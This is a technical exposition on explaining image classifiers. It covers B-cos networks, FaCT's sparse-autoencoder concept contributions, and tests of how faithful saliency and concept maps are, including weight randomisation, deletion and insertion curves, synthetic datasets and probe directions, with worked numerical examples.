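A unit in an ordinary network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$. The result depends on the lengths of the two vectors and on the angle between them: $w\cdot x=\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x,w)$. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, make two changes. They scale the weight vector to length 1, written $\hat w$, and raise the cosine to a power $B$:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\|x\|\,|c|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(c),\qquad c=\cos(x,\hat w).$$

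With $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With $B=2$, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.09, so the unit responds weakly to inputs that don't resemble its weights. Its output never exceeds $\|x\|$ and reaches that limit only when the input points in the same direction as the weights.

Training rewards a large logit for the correct class, and because of this limit, the network can produce one only if the units in each layer align with their inputs. Böhle and colleagues call this alignment pressure. It pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in pictures of the class, so the weights are recognisable when displayed as an image. Raising $B$ increases the pressure. The power also makes the unit non-linear, so the network can learn complicated functions without ReLUs.

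### A stack of layers as one matrix

Since $\|x\|\,c=\hat w\cdot x$, the formula for the unit can also be written as

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\tilde w(x)\cdot x,\qquad \tilde w(x)=|c|^{B-1}\hat w .$$

Once the input is known, $c$ is a number, so the unit is a weighted sum with weights $\tilde w(x)$. A different input gives a different $c$ and therefore different weights. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call such an operation dynamic-linear.

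Suppose a unit with $B=2$ and weights (0.6, 0.8) receives the input (4, 3). The input has length 5, and $\hat w\cdot x=2.4+2.4=4.8$, so the cosine between the weights and the input is 0.96. The effective weights for this input are 0.96 times (0.6, 0.8), or (0.576, 0.768), and the output is $4\times0.576+3\times0.768=4.608$. Each of the two input values contributes 2.304 to the output.

A whole layer does this for many units at once, with the weights as the rows of a matrix $\tilde W(x)$. The next layer multiplies the result by its own matrix, and multiplying by two matrices in turn is the same as multiplying once by their product. For $n$ layers, where $a_i$ is the output of layer $i$,

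$$f(x)=\tilde W_n(a_{n-1})\cdots\tilde W_2(a_1)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x=\tilde W_{1\to n}(x)\,x .$$

If the first layer in the example also has a unit with weights (1, 0), that unit's cosine is 0.8, its weights for this input are (0.8, 0), and its output is 3.2. A unit in the second layer with weights (0.6, 0.8) then receives (4.608, 3.2). Its weights for this input are about (0.57, 0.76), and it outputs 5.05. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products for each original input gives about 0.94 for the first input and 0.44 for the second. The two inputs contribute 3.74 and 1.31, which add up to 5.05.

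ReLU networks also give exact sums of this kind, but without the alignment that B-cos adds. Böhle and colleagues point out that a linear transform accurately summarises a ReLU network for each input, but that people usually can't make sense of this transform and it does poorly on quantitative tests of interpretability.

A pixel's contribution is its value times a weight, so a black pixel, whose three colour values are all 0, could never contribute. Böhle and colleagues therefore encode each pixel with six numbers, $(r,g,b,1-r,1-g,1-b)$. Black becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute like any other colour.

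Later B-cos networks include transformers. An attention layer fits the scheme because its attention weights act as the matrix for a given image. In the earlier example, where a patch of bare floor received 4 units of a concept from a patch of spilled pills, the trace assigns all 4 units to the pills patch.

### Concepts inside the forward pass

FaCT inserts the SAE at a layer $l$. At each position of the grid, the SAE turns the activation vector $F$ into concept amounts $U$ and then rebuilds an approximation $\breve F$:

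$$U=\mathrm{ReLU}(WF),\qquad \breve F=VU .$$

Here the columns of $V$ are the concept directions. The SAE keeps only the largest amounts at each position, usually the top 16 or 32, and sets the others to zero. Unlike the SAE described at the start, it has no constant (bias) terms in either step. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts on the activations of published B-cos networks on ImageNet images, leaving the networks' weights unchanged. They sampled positions in proportion to their contribution to the predicted logit, so the SAE learned mostly from the parts of the picture that affected the answer.

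The layers above the SAE receive $\breve F$ and never $F$. They are B-cos layers, so for this image they amount to one matrix, and rebuilding $\breve F$ from $U$ is a further multiplication. If $\tilde W^c_{i,j,k}$ is the resulting weight of concept $k$ at position $(i,j)$ for class $c$, then

$$\text{logit}_c=\sum_k\underbrace{\sum_{i,j}\tilde W^c_{i,j,k}\,U_{i,j,k}}_{\text{contribution of concept }k}.$$

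This is the first of FaCT's two sums. Contributions can be negative, because the weights can be.

The second sum runs from the pixels to the concept. The layers below the SAE also amount to one matrix. A ReLU multiplies each value by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it isn't, and keeping the largest amounts is likewise a multiplication by 1 or 0. Every step from the pixels to $U$ is therefore dynamic-linear, and

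$$\text{activation of concept }k=\sum_{i,j}U_{i,j,k}=\sum_p \tilde w_{k,p}(I)\cdot I_p ,$$

where $I_p$ holds the colour values of pixel $p$ and $\tilde w_{k,p}(I)$ holds their weights for this image. A bias in the SAE's encoder would break this sum, because part of the activation would then come from a constant that belongs to no pixel.

The same reasoning works between two layers with SAEs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues attribute 4.3% of the logit for "school bus" to an early concept for the colour yellow, and 2.9% of the activation of a late "wheel" concept to an early concept for curves. All classes share one list of concepts, so an author can also subtract the contributions to one logit from those to another. The differences add up to the gap between the two logits. In a photograph that the network got wrong, they show which concepts favoured "volleyball" over "basketball".

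### Where the reconstruction error goes

Like other concept methods, the SAE loses information, so $\breve F$ differs from $F$. The first sum still holds, because FaCT's logit is defined as the one computed from $\breve F$. FaCT makes its predictions with the rebuilt network, so the loss from rebuilding that Kůr and colleagues measure in ordinary networks is zero here.

The lost information lowers accuracy instead. This loss also means that the sums explain FaCT and not the B-cos network it came from, so a FaCT figure explains only FaCT's answer if the two disagree about a photograph.

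### Activation maps and contribution maps in FaCT

The second sum gives an activation map, which, as in other networks, can differ in shape from a contribution map. Suppose concept B's activation of 2 comes from two positions with 1 unit each, which trace back to two different wheels, and the positions' weights for "school bus" are 5 and 1. The activation map gives the wheels equal shares, while the contribution map gives them 5 and 1, which add up to B's contribution of 6. Multiplying each $U_{i,j,k}$ by its weight before tracing it to the pixels gives the contribution map, which is exact in the same sense.

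Parchami-Araghi and colleagues derive both maps but report seeing no difference between them in their experiments, so all their figures show activation. They give no measurement of how close the two maps are. The caption on such a map should therefore say "activation", even if the number printed beside it is a contribution.

### Accuracy and concept deletion

Adding the SAE reduced ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% for every network and layer that the researchers selected. They tested a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 (another convolutional network) and a small vision transformer. The baseline is the same B-cos network without an SAE, so the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers instead of ordinary ones. On the bird photographs of CUB, the loss was below 1%. The SAE adds little computation. DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 images without an SAE and 108 to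 112 seconds with one.

To test the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution and measured how far the top logit and the overall accuracy fell. They repeated the test with the same concepts ranked by saliency (the slope of the logit) and by Sobol index. Ranking by contribution gave the steepest drops on both convolutional networks, and the advantage was largest in earlier layers.

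The small test set weakens this result, since 400 images, 8 from each of 50 classes, are few for a claim about a thousand classes. The test also put the Sobol indices at a disadvantage. CRAFT estimates them with 32 sets of random draws, called designs, but it has few concepts per class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used only 4 designs because, with at least 8,192 concepts, even those required more than 32,000 forward passes per image. Estimates from so few designs are noisy, which may explain some of the gap. The number of passes also makes Sobol indices impractical for long lists of concepts.

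Accuracy dropped most sharply in an early layer, where it collapsed after the researchers removed a handful of concepts that were active in every image. They suspect that these concepts store the average activation vector, which an ordinary SAE could keep in its bias. FaCT's SAE has no bias, so it has to represent that constant part with concepts, and removing them damages the input to later layers whatever the image shows. When the researchers repeated the test but kept these concepts, the sudden collapse disappeared, and ranking by contribution still beat both alternatives.

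The comparison also left out occlusion and gradient times input, which rank concepts better than either tested alternative in the last layer of an ordinary network. The results are good evidence that FaCT's contributions rank concepts better than the two tested alternatives do, but they don't show that FaCT's ranking is the best available.

### Many different splits add up

A deletion test was worth running because an attribution can be complete, meaning its contributions add up exactly, and still be wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists adding up exactly as one possible measure of faithfulness, and notes that every complete method passes it trivially. It treats the drop after removing the top features as a separate measure.

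The function $f=x_1x_2$ has no single correct split, like the logit that required both an eye and a beak. At the input (2, 3), the output of 6 can be split as (6, 0), (0, 6) or (3, 3), and each split has a matching dynamic-linear form, with weights $(x_2,0)$, $(0,x_1)$ and $(x_2/2,x_1/2)$ respectively. Writing the output as input-dependent weights times the input therefore does not determine how much credit each input gets.

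A B-cos unit has the same ambiguity. These are four ways to score the inputs of the unit from the earlier example, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (4, 3):

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos weights times input | 2.304 | 2.304 | 4.608 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.659 | 2.949 | 4.608 |
| Average of the effects of adding the input first and adding it last | 2.064 | 2.544 | 4.608 |
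| Drop in output when the input is set to zero | 2.688 | 3.168 | 5.856 |

The first three rules are complete, but only the B-cos rule assigns the two inputs equal importance. It credits the second input with 2.304, but setting that input to zero lowers the output by 3.168. The second input supplies a term of the weighted sum and also helps align the input vector with the weights. Without it, the cosine falls from 0.96 to 0.6, which shrinks the first input's term as well. The B-cos rule treats the cosine as fixed, so it doesn't credit either input for changing it.

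Attention weights raise the same issue. If the floor patch attends to the pills patch because of something in the floor patch itself, the B-cos trace still attributes the entire contribution to the pills.

How far complete rules can disagree depends on how curved the function is. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider complete rules that give nothing to an input that never affects the output, and for which the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. They prove that any such rule equals gradient times input plus a remainder. If the rule is also stable under small changes to the model, they can bound the remainder by the function's curvature. The remainder is zero for a linear function, which agrees with the earlier result for the penultimate layer. FaCT's layers above the SAE are generally curved, so the choice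 of rule matters there.

They also show that completeness leads to a contradiction unless one fixes a baseline, because the contributions can't add up to the difference between the output for this image and the output for every other possible input at once. FaCT's baseline is an input of all zeros. For concepts, this is easy to understand as a picture in which no concept is active. An all-zero pixel input matches no real picture, because even a black pixel contains three ones in the six-number encoding.

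### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) raise a sharper objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether a reader can use an attribution to predict how the model would behave if an input changed. For example, a reader may want to know whether raising the input would raise the output, or whether the output depends on the input at all near its current value.

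Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, the method scores each input as if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs, have both properties. Suppose a reader has to decide between two descriptions of the model's local behaviour from the attribution alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of choosing correctly when one or the other description is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

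$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A reader who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

The proof uses models that behave differently near the image but have the same attribution. Suppose a model has one input, with baseline 0 and actual value 4. Its logit starts at 0, rises to 5 when the input is 2, returns to 0 at 4 and keeps falling. A second model's logit is the negative of the first's. Completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(4)-f(0)$, which is 0 for both models. Yet increasing the input slightly above 4 lowers the first model's logit and raises the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible class of models contains such a counterexample for any local behaviour and any attribution value.

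The theorem concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on three datasets of small images, with ten convolutional networks for each. They used each method to infer whether raising a single pixel's value would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, as did plain gradients and two other local methods, which had sometimes done much better on tabular data. A single pixel is a far smaller unit than a concept, so these results are weak evidence of how well concept contributions would do.

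### The reply from B-cos

Supporters of B-cos networks can answer that their matrix is the one the model applies. FaCT's weights are the numbers the network multiplied together to produce the logit for the image, while integrated gradients evaluates the network on inputs it was never given, along a line from an artificial baseline to the image. The three splits of $x_1x_2$ are equally good because that function has no separate weight for each input, but a B-cos unit has one learned weight per input.

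This reply has some force. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier proposal for networks of the form $\theta(x)^{\mathsf T}x$, says that such a network is no more interpretable than any other deep network if the weights $\theta(x)$ can vary freely, so it requires them to stay similar for similar inputs. B-cos uses a different constraint, alignment. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks that process graphs, argues that alignment gives the decomposition a meaning beyond its exact sum, because a unit can respond strongly only to an input that resembles its weights.

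The theorem also doesn't apply to every B-cos network. It requires a class of models whose outputs can vary freely between the baseline and the image. In a plain stack of B-cos layers, doubling the input doubles the output, because the cosines stay the same. The logit therefore changes linearly from the all-zero input to the actual one, which rules out the hump in the example above. Normalisation layers, which many practical networks contain, can break this property.

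But a reader can make the mistake covered by the theorem with a single B-cos unit. Take $B=2$, weights (0.28, 0.96) and the input (4, 3). The output is 3.2, of which 0.896 is credited to the first input. Raising the first input from 4 to 5 lowers the output to 3.14, although a reader would expect it to rise, because the input vector turns further away from the weights. Setting the first input to 0 instead lowers the output by 0.435, about half of its credit.

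The reply therefore supports a narrower claim than many readers will take from a figure. A contribution of 6 from "wheel" means 6 units of this logit came through the wheel concept, given the weights the network used for this picture. It doesn't mean that the logit would fall by 6 without the wheel, or that a more prominent wheel would raise it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions like these by running the model. They estimate that reliably checking whether ten watermark pixels affect a fairly smooth model takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. But checking the removal of one concept in FaCT takes only a single pass through the layers above the SAE, so an author who shows five concepts could print the measured drop beside each contribution with almost no extra computation.

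### What the exact sums cost

FaCT can't explain an existing network. To find out why a hospital's ordinary ResNet-50 made a diagnosis, someone would have to replace its layers, retrain it and add an SAE, and the explanation would then describe the new network. FaCT is useful for choosing a model to deploy or studying concepts in a network where they can be traced exactly, but less useful for auditing someone else's model.

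The contributions also depend on which SAE the researchers trained. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the concepts of SAEs that differed only in how many concepts could be active at a time. The similarity score was 0.76 for an early layer of DenseNet-121 and 0.70 for a late one, where 1 would mean identical concepts. Many concepts recur, but an SAE from another training run can divide the same logit among somewhat different concepts that add up just as exactly.

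Finally, people may not understand the concepts, and participants in the researchers' user study gave some of them low ratings. An author who leaves the puzzling ones out of a figure has to show their combined contribution, or the visible contributions will no longer add up to the logit. Training could instead favour concepts that people find easier to understand, but the researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether a network restricted to such concepts would be as accurate.

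## Testing whether a concept map reflects the model

An exact sum doesn't show that a map attributes the concept to the right pixels, so FaCT's maps need testing as much as any others. Most tests change one thing, such as the network's weights, the concept's direction or some of the pixels, and check whether the map or the network responds as the figure implies.

### Scrambling the weights

If a map explains what a network learned, it should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test heatmaps in two ways. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and after each step compared the new map of a picture with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a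 second network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A method that produces the same map for both networks can't explain how the pictures relate to their labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Its maps hardly changed in the weight test, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a photograph without a trained model.

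In maps made with integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had lost their learned weights, because both methods multiply by the pixel values. But the signs of the map values had changed, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately when signs were included. The maps still looked similar when signs were ignored, so a figure that shows only the size of each value would hide the change.

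Passing the tests shows that the map depends on the model's weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM, for example, passed, yet it highlighted an animal in a part of the picture that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' classifier couldn't use.

### Measuring how much a map has changed

The result also depends on the measure of similarity. One of Adebayo and colleagues' measures was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. For patches $A$ and $B$, it includes the factor

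$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within each patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how far the two patches rise and fall together, and $C$ is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is about zero and the factor is small. The weight test counts low similarity as a good result, so a method that outputs noise does very well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this and argue that it favours gradient maps, which are noisy in ReLU networks.

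They also dispute that scrambling should change a faithful map completely. Scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after scrambling. Binder and colleagues scrambled a VGG16 above its twelfth layer and found that relevance maps still left lakes and grass blank and marked the outline of a fish. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. In a ResNet-34, the logits after a layer was scrambled were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

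When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the picture with a blurred copy, guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation beat the gradient methods by a wide margin. The weight test gave nearly the opposite ranking. A high similarity score is therefore a weak reason to reject a method.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing, so that noise in the map no longer counts as sensitivity. The other drops the comparison. It measures the entropy of a map, which is high when the map's values are spread evenly over many levels, and computes the relative rise after all the weights become random:

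$$\frac{\text{entropy after}-\text{entropy before}}{\text{entropy before}}.$$

The entropy test moved guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, and no method was best on every task. Maps of random numbers, which should always come last, sometimes beat Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies), but only by small margins. Hedström and colleagues also rated how steady each test is under trivial noise and how strongly it reacts to severe disruption. All versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

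Smooth maps can produce the opposite error. The cosine between the two-patch maps (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) is 0.98, although they rank the patches in opposite order. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that a transformer's built-in map had a cosine of 0.963 with the original map after full randomisation. The top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The map therefore fails the test when similarity is measured by cosine but passes when it is measured by overlap.

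Some of the similarity between maps comes from the photograph itself. LIME and KernelSHAP often score superpixels, which are segments of similar neighbouring pixels. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that the edges in maps made before and after full randomisation still had a correlation of about 0.86 for both methods on VGG16 and a vision transformer, although the ranking of the pixels had changed. Achtibat and colleagues' concept atlas also divides the photograph into segments, so its outlines would look sensible whatever the network computed. For a concept map, the rank correlation of the signed values and the overlap of the top patches are safer than a general impression of likeness.

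### When the task decides the result

In a picture of a handwritten digit on an empty background, the digit is the only thing a map can reasonably mark. A sound method may therefore produce similar maps for a trained and an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that photographs with a single centred object may cause the same problem.

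To check, they took half the digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the whole ones. To do this, the network must rely on something an untrained network wouldn't single out. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks, even on whole digits. So its failure in Adebayo and colleagues' version of the test was due at least partly to the pictures.

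Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but doubt that it helps in choosing between methods, because both methods they tried pass once the task is suitable. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that randomisation changed the maps from every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. The test takes little compute and can still catch a map that does not depend on the model, but most serious methods will pass.

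### Random directions and untrained models

How scrambling a model's weights should affect a concept map depends on which layers are scrambled and on the type of map. A map that traces a concept's activation uses only the layers below the concept, so scrambling the layers above should leave it unchanged. A contribution map also depends on the layers above, so scrambling them should change it.

Scrambling the lower layers also causes a problem, because the concept's direction came from activations that the network no longer produces. A researcher can keep the old direction, which now means little, or extract new concepts from the scrambled network, though there may be no "wheel" among them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) extracted new concepts with CRAFT. On a ResNet-50 with random weights, the three most relevant concepts for "chain saw" mainly grouped crops by colour and looked nothing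 like the trained network's concepts. This is a reasonable pass for CRAFT, but the illustration covers one class and relies on visual judgement. A reader who saw only the random network's crops might also have accepted them as a concept, because crops that share a colour are easy to name.

Replacing the concept's direction with a random one tests whether the map is evidence that the concept is more than an arbitrary pattern. An attribution method can faithfully trace even a random direction to its pixels. If the resulting map looks as convincing as the map for "wheel", the tracing may be fine, but the "wheel" map doesn't provide that evidence. Shuffling the weights of an SAE's concepts gives a similar control while keeping the same set of values.

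Experiments on language models suggest that trained models may not score much better than such controls. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the resulting concepts scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained transformers.

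Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the trained language model unchanged and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). One language model described each concept from the texts that activated it most, and a second used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. The predictions averaged 0.90 accuracy for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for one whose concept directions had to stay close to their random starting values. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder weights, which determine what activates each concept, at random values, about 30% of the concepts still scored above 0.7.

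The constraint behind the 0.88 was fairly loose, since each direction could turn up to about 37 degrees from its starting value. SAEs with fully random directions also explained only 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for one ordinary type. These results show that a concept with a clear name and coherent examples can come from partly random weights. They don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, and they may not apply to image models.

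Accuracy is also weak evidence that a model's concepts match their names. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model adds named concepts to a network that is already trained. When *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the learned concepts with the same number of random directions, accuracy dropped only slightly. With enough random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a concept layer.

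A fair control must also be selected in the same way as the concepts shown. If a paper shows the five clearest concepts out of 16,384, it should compare them with the five clearest from a randomised sparse autoencoder (SAE) of the same size. A single random direction is too weak a control because it hasn't been selected for clarity.

### Removing and adding pixels

Pixel deletion and insertion directly test how a map ranks pixels. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output. A lower score is better for deletion and a higher one for insertion, and the map should score better than a random order of pixels.

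A test of a concept map must record the quantity the map is meant to explain. If the map shows which pixels activate the "wheel" concept, the test should record that concept's activation, as CaFE's insertion test does. If the map shows how "wheel" raised the "school bus" logit, the test should record the concept's contribution to that logit, because the logit alone would also reflect every other effect of removing the pixels.

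Removing a pixel means giving it some other value, and that choice can decide which map wins. In the earlier example, three patches had values of 2, 1 and 4 and weights of 0.5, 3 and −0.5, which gave a total of 2. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 ranks them 2, 1, 3, while a baseline of 1 gives the order 1, 2, 3. A deletion test on this weighted sum gives:

| Value of removed patches | Order of removal | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
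|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Each ranking scores best when the test uses the same replacement value as the attribution. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues more generally that deletion and insertion rankings depend heavily on how the test fills in removed pixels.

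Some replacements make the test almost useless. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared four of them on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Three overwrote patches with a fixed value: an extreme black, an extreme white or the lowest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the other patches from attending to the removed ones, so that their content drops out of the computation. These are the areas under the deletion curve (lower is better):

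| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

Blacking out patches quickly destroyed the network's confidence even in random order, probably because such pixel values never occur in real scans. A good map could therefore do little better than chance. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's advantage over chance was about twenty times as large as with black patches.

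The study also reports that the best method changed with the replacement. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout each ranked first with some replacements, but their confidence intervals overlapped heavily, so the evidence that replacements reverse the order of the top two is weaker than the evidence that some replacements hide real differences. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, though this matters less for a test of what the classifier itself relies on.

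Attention masking works only for transformers, and a picture with half its patches missing may still be unfamiliar to the network. Other repairs work with any network design. Binder and colleagues' blurred patches keep the picture's rough colours, and a benchmark called ROAD uses replacements that stay closer to the training data. ROAR, an earlier benchmark, removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training pictures and retrains the network. In its experiments, several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings. Retraining makes the altered pictures familiar, but it also replaces the network the map was supposed to explain. If a bird's head and tail both identify the species, the new network can learn to use the tail when the head is removed, even though the original relied on the head.

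*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score and repeats the evaluation with two kinds of replacement. This is a sensible minimum for a concept paper. But the combined score can hide that a map does well on one test and badly on the other. An author who claims only that the marked pixels are enough, or only that the network needs them, should report the insertion or deletion curve that tests that claim.

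### Whether the tests agree

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used 20 metrics to compare 17 explanation methods and produced about 326,000 maps. They warn that rankings can be unreliable when metrics conflict, and that studies using only one or a few metrics risk selection bias.

Metrics meant to measure faithfulness can also give different results. *DocXEval* (2026) ranked explanation methods for models that read documents, then correlated the rankings from different metrics. One metric, sensitivity-n, had moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others. Two more had no correlation with any other faithfulness metric and did not reliably separate the methods.

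The tests can legitimately disagree because the weight test measures whether a map depends on the model, while deletion measures whether the map ranks pixels by their effect. But when two deletion tests disagree only because one paints patches black, the disagreement mostly reflects the choice of fill, not the quality of the map. Averaging all the metrics into one rank would hide the difference between these two kinds of disagreement. It is better to choose the test that fits the figure's claim before looking at the results.

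### Pictures with a known cause

Nobody knows the correct concept map for an ordinary photograph, so researchers can test maps on pictures they build themselves, in which they control what determines the answer.

FunnyBirds, a data set that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds with interchangeable parts such as beaks, wings and tails. A researcher can redraw a bird without its beak, measure how much the class score falls and compare the drop with the importance an explanation assigned to the beak. Redrawing the bird avoids the worst problem of pixel deletion, which is that it leaves a grey hole in the picture.

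Yona and Greenfeld built a simpler test from photographs. They placed two small pictures side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and the other from a group of five that included baboons. The correct label was always the class from the espresso group, so the network had to learn to ignore the other picture. Before training on these pairs, a ResNet-18 with random weights and an ordinary pretrained one both gave maps that marked the two pictures. After training, plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked only the relevant picture in the few examples shown. The network had not fully learned the task, with an accuracy of about 77%.

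A planted shortcut works in the same way. A researcher might paste a small coloured square into most training pictures of one class, much as source tags had appeared on the horse photographs by accident. The researcher then adds the square to other pictures to confirm that it changes the network's answer. If it does, a good map should mark the square. Without that check, a map that leaves the square blank could be right, because the network may not have learned to use the square.

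These tests can also cover the concepts themselves. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost exclusively the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. If image SAEs behave similarly, rare concepts are the most likely to be missing or wrong, and accurate tracing will not fix that.

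If a method passes a test on controlled pictures, it can find the kind of cause the researchers built in. But a pasted square or a drawn beak is a compact object, and the method may do worse on a texture or on evidence spread over a whole scene.

### Overlap with human masks

Many papers score a map by its overlap with a mask, a hand-drawn outline of the object. The network may rely on evidence outside the mask, as with the brain tumours earlier, so the overlap measures plausibility.

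A concept map that marks the right location may not reflect the model faithfully. In the breast MRI study, all the class-specific methods marked the lesion in malignant cases, but their results on the deletion and insertion tests differed considerably.

Overlap between a concept map and a mask is evidence of faithfulness only when independent evidence shows that the network uses the masked region and little else. In Yona and Greenfeld's pairs, any network that performs the task well must do this. For an ordinary photograph, a researcher would have to change the object and the background separately and measure the effect of each. Overlap is then a convenient summary for many images.

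### A map that exposes the wrong concept

Masks can also help test whether a concept has the right name. Authors usually support the claim that a concept direction learned from labelled pictures represents the label by reporting how accurately it separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found that this accuracy can be high even when the direction represents something other than the label.

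In one experiment, researchers trained a linear classifier for each of 148 objects on activations from a late layer of a ResNet-50, using 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that didn't. For each object, they then collected 50 of the classifier's false positives, which were pictures it had wrongly classified as containing the object, and used them as the positive examples for a second classifier. Although the second classifier was trained without any labelled examples of the object, it detected the object in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first classifier and 50% for guessing.

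The two directions had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms. Some of the 0.62 comes from the procedure, because the first classifier's mistakes supplied the examples for the second. The 74% is harder to dismiss, because it shows that things that merely accompany an object are enough to detect it quite well.

To see what the ordinary classifiers relied on, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split each classifier's score among the positions of the activation grid:

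$$\phi_p=\frac{b}{P}+\sum_j v_{j,p}\,a_{j,p}.$$

Here $a_{j,p}$ is the activation of filter $j$ at position $p$, $v_{j,p}$ is its weight in the concept direction, $b$ is the classifier's constant and $P$ is the number of positions. The values add up exactly to the classifier's score. For "car", the maps marked wheels but also stretches of road. For "building", they often marked the upper corners of the picture, possibly because these help show whether a photograph was taken outdoors.

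Such a map accurately shows a badly chosen direction. Poor tracing isn't the cause, because the split is exact at the level of the grid. But the grid's cells can depend on distant pixels, so the map alone can't prove that the evidence came from the road or the sky.

Changing the pixels provides that evidence. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues placed the objects on random backgrounds and measured the accuracy again. They also computed the share of the map's positive values that fell inside the object's mask:

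| How they learned the direction | Accuracy | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Share inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Classifier with equal weights at all positions | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Training on object masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Training on masks, equal weights at all positions | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The ordinary classifier did little better than guessing on random backgrounds. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop, but the maps and the accuracies both suggest that these directions mix the object with its usual surroundings. The share of the map inside the object's mask should be compared with the object's size, because a uniform map would score 10% for an object that fills 10% of the picture.

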